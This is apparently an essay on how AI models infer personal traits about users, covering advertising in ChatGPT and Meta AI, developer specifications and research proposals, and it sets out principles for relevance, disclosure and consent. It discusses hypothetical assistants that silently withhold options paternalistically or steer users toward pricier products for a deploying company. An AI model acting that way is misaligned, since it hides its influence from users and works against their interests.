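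OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. It shows no advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts are under 18. It does not allow advertisements near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promises guardrails against narrow targeting.

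OpenAI's exclusion of sensitive topics governs where an advertisement appears. Suppose the assistant's memory records that Alice is ill, and she asks for help planning a holiday. An advertisement beside that answer would not be near a health topic, even if her illness had helped to select it. OpenAI says it never gives advertisers health information, but this doesn't settle whether its own system may use such information to choose advertisements. OpenAI also doesn't name money trouble or divorce among the excluded topics, though both can be as private as illness.

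An advertiser may also learn more from a click than from the totals. If a company aims an advertisement at people training for a marathon, it can guess that someone who clicks on it probably runs, even though OpenAI has disclosed nothing about that person.

When advertisements arrive, a prompt lets users choose whether to personalise them. If a user declines, OpenAI selects advertisements using the current topic and limited information such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. In the settings, users may be able to see and delete the topics used to select advertisements, and exclude past chats and memory. They can also ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement. Users who want no advertisements must pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and features.

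Meta gives users of its assistant less choice. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to select the ads and other content they see on its platforms. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. The company began notifying users on 7 October and pointed them to existing tools, such as Ads Preferences, for adjusting what they see. But The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads* reports that people can opt out only by not using the assistant.

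Meta excludes conversations about religious views, political opinions, health and ethnicity from advertising, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations*. It also keeps WhatsApp conversations from affecting its other platforms unless users have linked their accounts. These limits are useful, but conversations about other topics can reveal the same sensitive information. Like the customer with unscented lotion in her basket, a woman who asks Meta AI to compare prams may reveal that she is pregnant without mentioning her health.

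Meta and OpenAI gain from showing advertisements that people are more likely to click. Users gain a free or cheaper service and perhaps more relevant offers. This benefit depends less on the inference than it does with personalised answers, because the service could instead show advertisements based only on the current topic. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were also warier of advertisers than of the assistant's provider.

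### Who benefits and who finds out

The companies' settings differ as much as the uses do.

| Use | Main beneficiaries | How the user finds out | Can she correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Users and OpenAI | Summary and Sources, both incomplete | Yes, though removal may take several steps |
| Answers fitted to guessed politics | Perhaps users who want familiar views | Possibly through Sources | Only indirectly, through memory or instructions |
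| Gemini's Personal Intelligence | Users and Google | She turns it on, and Gemini tries to explain its sources | Yes, though Gemini may overlook it |
| Age prediction | Children, parents and OpenAI | Email, prompt and account settings | Yes, with a selfie or document where available |
| Distress alerts | Teenagers at risk and their parents | Unclear | Unclear |
| Advertisements in ChatGPT | OpenAI, advertisers and users of the free version | Labels, reasons and a list of topics | She can delete topics or turn off personalisation |
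| Advertisements from Meta AI | Meta and advertisers | Notices from October 2025 | She can adjust preferences but not opt out |

Age prediction comes with the clearest notice to users and the clearest way to appeal, although it can also restrict what they may do. A restriction is hard to hide, and users who lose features will complain. A guess about a user's politics that only changes which ideas the assistant presents first attracts no complaints, so a company has less reason to build a way to contest it.

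None of these settings helps people who appear in someone else's conversations. Garimella found identifying information about other people, such as children's names, spouses' employers and former partners' behaviour, in 703 memories belonging to 205 users. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a report on changes to Facebook's privacy policy, Facebook also records what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. When Alice asks for help with her email about sick leave, her assistant may conclude that her manager is unsympathetic to illness. The manager has no summary where he can read this, and only Alice can correct it if she has misjudged him.

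## What should an assistant do before using an inference about its own user?

A lender that estimates whether an applicant will repay is protecting its own money, and the applicant knows it. An assistant is supposed to work for the person it makes inferences about. She came to it for help, probably wants it to understand her, and may have told it things she would never tell a bank. This makes many of its inferences easier to defend than charging someone more because of a letter in their address. A good tutor notices when a pupil is lost, and we don't expect the tutor to ask permission first.

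The relationship also creates risks that insurance customers rarely face. The assistant may be presumptuous, responding to who it thinks the user is instead of what she asked. Even when its guess is correct, it may be paternalistic, leaving something out for her own good without consulting her. It may also have a conflict of interest, because the company that runs it can profit from the same guess. Suppose an assistant works out that a user has recently lost her husband. It could use this to explain what happens to his pension, to steer her away from discussing death when she wants to, or to help an advertiser sell her a funeral plan. She would have trouble telling which it was doing, because she sees only the answers.

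### What the developers have written

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions do not cover. A model can hardly do this without inferring things about people, and the new version has a section on how a model should use what it knows or guesses about a user.

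*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the Model Spec's rules. The model should not use a fact about the user just because it has it. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the fact is out of date or misread, or that the wrong person will see the answer. It should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded, and should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

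These rules address several of the mistakes researchers have found in practice, such as overgeneralising from a single request. The Spec also calls for contextual integrity. In its example, a user tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant and, in a later conversation, asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. ChatGPT must keep the pregnancy out of the message (Loupia, 2026, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*).

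That case is easy, since hardly anyone would defend announcing the pregnancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. In a harder version, a woman who has told ChatGPT nothing about a pregnancy asks it to recommend a restaurant, and it infers from her questions that she is probably pregnant. The original example does not settle whether ChatGPT may leave out a sushi bar without telling her.

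Two of the Spec's rules are in tension here. Mowshowitz reports that, under the Spec, models should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. According to Cornelißen, the Spec also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and that a model must answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. But the duty to answer questions mainly helps people who already suspect something, because a woman who doesn't know that the sushi bar is missing won't wonder about it or ask.

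The Spec is clearer about paternalism. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but even if it correctly predicts what the user would eventually decide, it should not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

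Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment and character than OpenAI's rules do. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It asks Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. It also lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh. This approach gives users fewer specific rules to cite if they think the model has overstepped.

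Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published guidelines, and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. Those models are now old, and the test predates the new rules on context, so it is still unclear how well current models follow these rules.

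### Whose assistant is it?

The written rules also rank the people an assistant serves. Under the new Spec, users direct the model's work within limits set by the developers who build applications with it, and those developers work within limits set by OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A travel company that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model is such a developer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that users may not see a developer's instructions and that users and developers may have different goals. OpenAI gave developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will do worse in an open market.

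Competition does little to protect people from the misuse of inferences. If the travel company's assistant guesses that a customer is desperate to get home to a sick parent and shows him the most expensive flights first, the customer has no reason to switch companies, because he doesn't know about the guess. Competition failed to protect the General Motors drivers for the same reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises about loyalty to users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does the user no good. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. Promoting the expensive flights would breach either promise on a strict reading, though on a looser one the travel company is only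 choosing what to advertise, as shops do.

One way to tell loyal uses of an inference from disloyal ones is to ask whether the assistant would use it the same way if only the user gained. An assistant working only for the traveller would still list the fastest flights first if it guessed he was in a hurry, but it would have no reason to list the most expensive ones first. Outsiders would find this test hard to apply because fast flights are often expensive, but a company can apply it by comparing its assistant's answers with and without the commercial instruction.

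### Proposals from researchers

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) examined when it is ethical for a model to guess a user's background and adjust its answer. A model might tell a user who writes "color" that a football is brown, and one who writes "colour" that it is black and white, because it guesses that the first is American and the second British. Researchers cannot set this guess directly, so Jin and colleagues estimated its effect by changing cues in the prompt. They also drew on three moral traditions to ask about an action's consequences, the duties it respects or breaks, and whether the people affected could agree to it.

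For the football, all three questions favour using the inference, because the answer is more useful, it breaks no duty, and few people would object. Writing a weaker essay for someone whose request suggests little schooling is hard to defend on any of the three. The questions can have conflicting answers when a model tailors its responses politically, as when ChatGPT suggested church programmes to an invented conservative user. A user may enjoy answers that match her views, and even agree to get them, but it is bad for a country if everyone gets such answers.

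A more direct approach is to show users what the model has inferred about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that they could read these inferences from an open model's internal state. They built a display next to the chat that showed the user's inferred age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, updated during the conversation. Users could also change these settings and see how the answers changed. People who tried it liked seeing what the model had inferred, felt more in control, and used the display to discover biased behaviour.

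A dashboard has an advantage over asking the model what it assumes, because the model's explanation is just more generated text and may not match what produced the answer. But a screen with room for four traits would not fit the hundreds of inferences that Monteiro and colleagues drew about a typical participant. A dashboard would therefore work better for a few broad traits that affect many answers than for a single guess, such as that the user is pregnant, that matters to one answer.

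Monteiro and colleagues propose giving users different controls at different stages. When the system forms an inference, users could see it with the messages it was based on, and accept or reject it. While the system keeps the inference, users could correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. Before the system passes it on, users could approve each recipient and purpose. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of how much effort this requires. A person who must approve several hundred inferences will soon approve them without reading them.

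Software could do some of this checking. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program on human judgments to detect traits that a user's chats did not properly support. It caught 93% of the faulty traits, but about four in ten of those it flagged were sound. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only makes the assistant recheck the evidence, but much less so if it deletes the trait. The people whose judgments trained the program also disagreed a good deal, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A rule that an assistant may use only "well-supported" inferences would therefore leave many cases open to dispute.

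### Relevance and benefit

There is no consensus on what an assistant owes its user before it acts on an inference about them, but the risks of presumption, paternalism and divided loyalty suggest some possible principles. The first is that the inference should be relevant to the request. A user who asks for help with something gives the assistant a reason to think about whatever bears on it, and usually about nothing else. Most participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues judged an inference partly by whether its use matched their reason for sharing the material in the chat. One participant, who had asked for ideas for a class called "acting for business", disliked being described as interested in acting.

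An assistant should count an inference as relevant only if the answer would be noticeably worse for this user without it. For example, a user's inferred pregnancy is relevant to an exercise plan but not to a spreadsheet formula. This test is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues gave their judges, which counted a trait as relevant if it would affect the answer in any way. Models applying that standard selected far too many traits.

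A relevant inference can still work against the user. If an assistant guesses that someone buys on impulse, the guess is relevant to his request for a new phone, but it would also be very useful to a shop. So a second principle is that the assistant should use an inference to benefit the user by his own standards. It could mention a phone's cost over two years, and he could ignore it. Hiding the expensive models might save him money, but he did not ask anyone to manage his spending. This resembles Stone and Mittelstadt's example of an excellent investor, who has no right to take over a friend's finances.

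Users' own standards can be hard to discover, and people sometimes want an assistant to overrule their impulses. If a user has asked for help spending less, the assistant has permission to argue with him about buying a phone. Without such a request, it should raise the consideration and let the user decide.

### Saying what the assistant has assumed

Anthropic's test is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This works well against manipulation, because someone exploiting a user's loneliness to keep her talking would rather not say so. It works less well against sincere paternalism, since a relative who hides someone's cigarettes may be happy to admit it. The test is stronger if the assistant also considers whether the user would object on learning what it had inferred and done.

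This suggests a third principle, that an assistant should use an inference only if it is willing to state the inference and its basis. It does not have to announce every guess. "Since you seem to be short of money" is an unpleasant way to begin an answer about laptops, and it may be wrong. The assistant can instead state the assumption that shaped its answer, such as "I've assumed a budget of about €600." The user can then correct the figure without having to read a judgment about her finances. If she asks where the figure came from, the assistant should answer truthfully.

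Using an inference can also be less disturbing when the user can see it being used. One participant told Monteiro and colleagues that an advertisement-style recommendation felt less intrusive than a change in how the assistant talked, which was "when it gets creepy". This seems right when an assistant adopts a gentler tone because it suspects depression. The user can ignore a recommendation but may mistake the altered tone for the assistant's ordinary one.

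The principle depends on explanations that users cannot fully check. OpenAI said in 2025 that it hides its models' intermediate reasoning from users, except perhaps in summary, for competitive reasons and because the reasoning may contain material that breaks its rules. Companies could let independent auditors compare a sample of explanations with the information the model used. They could also change a cue to see whether the answer changes, as Jin and colleagues did, which works even if the model's explanation is unreliable.

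### An exercise plan

Fourth, an assistant should ask the user when a mistake would have serious consequences. In a hypothetical case, a user wants a plan to get fit over the next three months. From her earlier questions about nausea, folic acid and loose clothing, the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she is pregnant. Ignoring that possibility is risky too, because an ordinary plan might include exercises that are unsuitable in pregnancy.

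The assistant could write a pregnancy plan without saying why. Suppose this gains 2 points if she is pregnant and loses 5 if she isn't, because she gets a plan that is too easy for her and may be upset if she works out the reason. If *p* is the probability that she is pregnant, silent tailoring is worth

2*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 5

At 70%, this comes to 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. Asking her is worth 0.5, because the plan will then fit but the question may be unwelcome. An answer that is safe in both cases, such as a plan built on walking, swimming and light strength work, is worth 1.

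| Chance of pregnancy | Silent tailoring | Asking | Answer safe in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Silently tailoring the answer is better than asking when the probability of pregnancy is above about 79%, and better than giving the safe answer only when it is above about 86%. At 70%, pregnancy is much more likely than not, but silent tailoring is still the worst of these options.

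How confident an assistant should be in a guess before using it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong guess lost 20 points, silently tailoring the answer would be better than giving the safe answer only if the assistant were more than about 95% confident. If it lost 1 point, as when an assistant guesses that someone likes spicy food, 67% confidence would be enough, and stopping to ask would be a nuisance. This supports letting assistants make trivial guesses freely but requiring much more certainty for serious ones.

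The figures also assume that a model reporting 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. If it reports 90% confidence in cases where it is right only 80% of the time, silent tailoring is worth 0.6 and the safe answer is still better. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* describes an assistant making the same inference about a writer who was not pregnant.

An average doesn't show how the harm from mistakes is spread across users. Among 1,000 women for whom the assistant's estimate was 70%, 300 would get a plan for a pregnancy they did not have. Some of those 300 may have had a miscarriage or be struggling to conceive, and they could lose far more than 5 points. The assistant would be setting the point values for all 1,000 women without knowing which kind of mistake each would mind most.

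The sum also leaves out the user's claim to be told about the inference and to object to it. If the chance were 95%, silent tailoring would be worth 1.65 and would clearly win. But she might still reasonably want to decide for herself whether her pregnancy should enter the conversation. She may not have told her partner, or she may want an hour when nobody treats her as pregnant. A gain in convenience doesn't override that claim, though it may be a good reason to ask her.

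The assistant should also ask in a way that doesn't reveal its guess or demand an answer, as "Are you pregnant?" would. A fitness instructor would ask every new client whether there is any injury, health condition or pregnancy that the plan should allow for, and an assistant can do the same. The user can then mention the pregnancy, say no, or ignore the question. The assistant doesn't use its inference until the user has answered. Target also hid its inference, by placing baby advertisements among ones for lawn mowers, but it did so to keep using the inference.

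The assistant should also be open about giving a safer answer. If it gives her a gentle plan because it suspects she is pregnant and says nothing, she gets less than she asked for and doesn't know it. It could say that the plan avoids high-impact exercise and offer a harder version. If she then says that she is pregnant, the assistant should use that fact instead of its guess for the plan, and not keep it for other purposes unless she agrees.

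### Correction, passing on and sensitive traits

A user should also be able to correct an inference just by saying "that's wrong" in the conversation. The correction should last and apply to any conclusions the assistant drew from the mistake. The user should not have to reveal the truth, as Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users did.

Being able to correct an inference doesn't help a user whothinks it is true but doesn't want it used. One participant interviewed by Monteiro and colleagues wanted information that was useful only in a particular chat to disappear afterwards. Expiry would suit the exercise plan well, because the record of a pregnancy would otherwise outlast the pregnancy. Easy correction also doesn't justify careless guessing. If an assistant guesses freely and relies on users to object, they have to do the work of keeping it accurate, and any mistakes they don't notice will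 remain.

A sixth principle is that the assistant should pass on only what the task requires, and only with the user's agreement. Several participants in that study wanted to approve each transfer. A complete ban on passing on inferences would make many tasks impossible. For example, an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes may have to ask for a refrigerator. It can do this without mentioning medicine, and show her the message before sending it. It should not pass its conclusion to an advertiser, an insurer or an employer, because nothing she asked for requires that.

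Finally, an assistant should meet a higher bar before using inferences about sensitive traits, since a false guess about someone's sexuality or health can do more harm, and a true one can expose them. European law lists such traits, but the list does not quite match what people consider sensitive. When Monteiro and colleagues divided inferences into six types, participants were least comfortable with the provider using inferences about relationships (3.11 out of 5) and most comfortable with it using those about interests (4.17). One participant was most protective of unpublished research. The legal list is a reasonable minimum, and an assistant should add whatever its user has treated as private.

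The higher bar should apply to what an assistant infers about its user, and to using what the user said for a purpose they did not have in mind. One objection is that this could give worse service to people who are ill or belong to minorities. For example, an assistant might ignore a diabetic man's blood sugar when suggesting recipes. But if he has told the assistant about his diabetes so that it can help with meals, it can use that information without inferring anything.

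### Where the principles conflict

A user might ask an assistant to help her find a home for her dog, close her bank accounts and write letters to old friends. The assistant could infer that she is considering suicide, but she never mentions it and may be emigrating. The inference would be highly sensitive, rest on thin evidence and go beyond her request. If the assistant mechanically applied the principles of relevance and of a higher bar for sensitive traits, it would say nothing about suicide and help with the letters.

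Staying silent would be a mistake, because she could die and asking her would do little harm. The higher bar makes sense for actions taken without her knowledge, but not for asking her a question. The assistant can say what it noticed, ask whether she is thinking of ending her life, and tell her where to get immediate help. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to provide basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise.

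Alerting someone else without her agreement is a much larger step. It is easiest to justify when the danger appears serious and immediate, talking to her has failed, and the person alerted can help. Even then, the inference may be wrong, and a visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous. A provider that intends to send such alerts should tell users in advance. Some may then confide less, which is a real loss, but otherwise they would confide without knowing that the provider might alert someone.

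Asking may not work when an assistant suspects that its user is a child. A 14-year-old who wants violent roleplay has a strong incentive to say he is 19. The principle of benefit by the user's own standards also carries less weight, since we do not let children decide everything about what is good for them. But if the assistant is wrong, it treats an adult as a child, and she may have to prove her age to a stranger.

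The assistant can reduce the damage by giving its guess about the user's age more weight when the stakes of the request are higher. It doesn't need to know the user's age to help with fractions, and it can answer a question about contraception with accurate information that suits both teenagers and adults. It has to choose only for requests like sexual roleplay. A fairly modest suspicion that the user is a child may be enough to refuse those, because an adult would lose some entertainment while a child could suffer real harm. The assistant should say that age is the reason so that an adult can appeal. This approach is narrower than switching a whole account to a restricted version, as ChatGPT's age prediction can do, but a determined child might get around it more easily.

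On a shared device, telling the user about an inference can cause harm. Suppose a couple share an account, and the woman has asked about nausea and folic acid. If the man then asks for a weekend itinerary and the assistant explains that it left out the wine tasting because of a possible pregnancy, it may reveal something she hasn't told him. The assistant may also be wrong about whom it is describing. Monteiro and colleagues found inferences drawn from messages written by another user of a shared account.

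In this case, the assistant should be willing to state an inference to its user but must not pass it on to anyone else, and it usually cannot verify who is typing. It is better to leave sensitive guesses from earlier conversations out of the answer, so that there is nothing to explain. The assistant could ask whether the travellers have any dietary or health needs, as it would ask anyone. If he asks directly what the assistant has inferred about the account's user, the provider could require a password before showing sensitive conclusions. That protects her only if they don't also share the password, so separate profiles would be safer.

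An assistant may infer something about a user that the user does not know. Over several weeks, a man who uses an assistant for work mentions that he is always thirsty, gets up several times a night and has lost weight without trying. He has never asked about his health. These can be signs of diabetes, which a blood test can detect and doctors can treat. Under the relevance principle, his request for help with a sales report gives the assistant no reason to bring this up. Google's aim of avoiding proactive assumptions about health would also be a reason not to mention it.

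Yet most people would want to know if something they said in a conversation about sales suggested they might be ill, and a good friend who noticed would tell them. The assistant should therefore raise an inference unrelated to the task when the possible benefit is large, the user can act on the information, and waiting would be harmful. It should avoid a diagnosis and start by telling the user that he has mentioned thirst, broken sleep and weight loss, which a doctor could check with a simple test. He can then judge the evidence himself. He may know, for example, that he has just started a diet and drinks four litres of water a day.

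An assistant should limit how often it warns users about illnesses it has inferred, because some warnings will be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an undiagnosed illness, and the assistant warns 90% of them and 5% of the others. It would warn 90 people who are ill and 495 who are not, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. For diabetes that may be acceptable, because a false alarm usually leads to a week of worry and a blood test.

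Using an inference would be much harder to accept if the assistant had noticed a change in the user's writing that can precede dementia. A false alarm could cause months of fear, and even after a correct warning the user might be able to do little to prevent the disease. Some people would still want to know, so that they could make a will or see more of their families, and others would not. The assistant cannot ask the user's preference once it suspects something, because the question would reveal the suspicion. The provider would have to ask every user in advance, and default to "don't tell me" for anyone who has not chosen.
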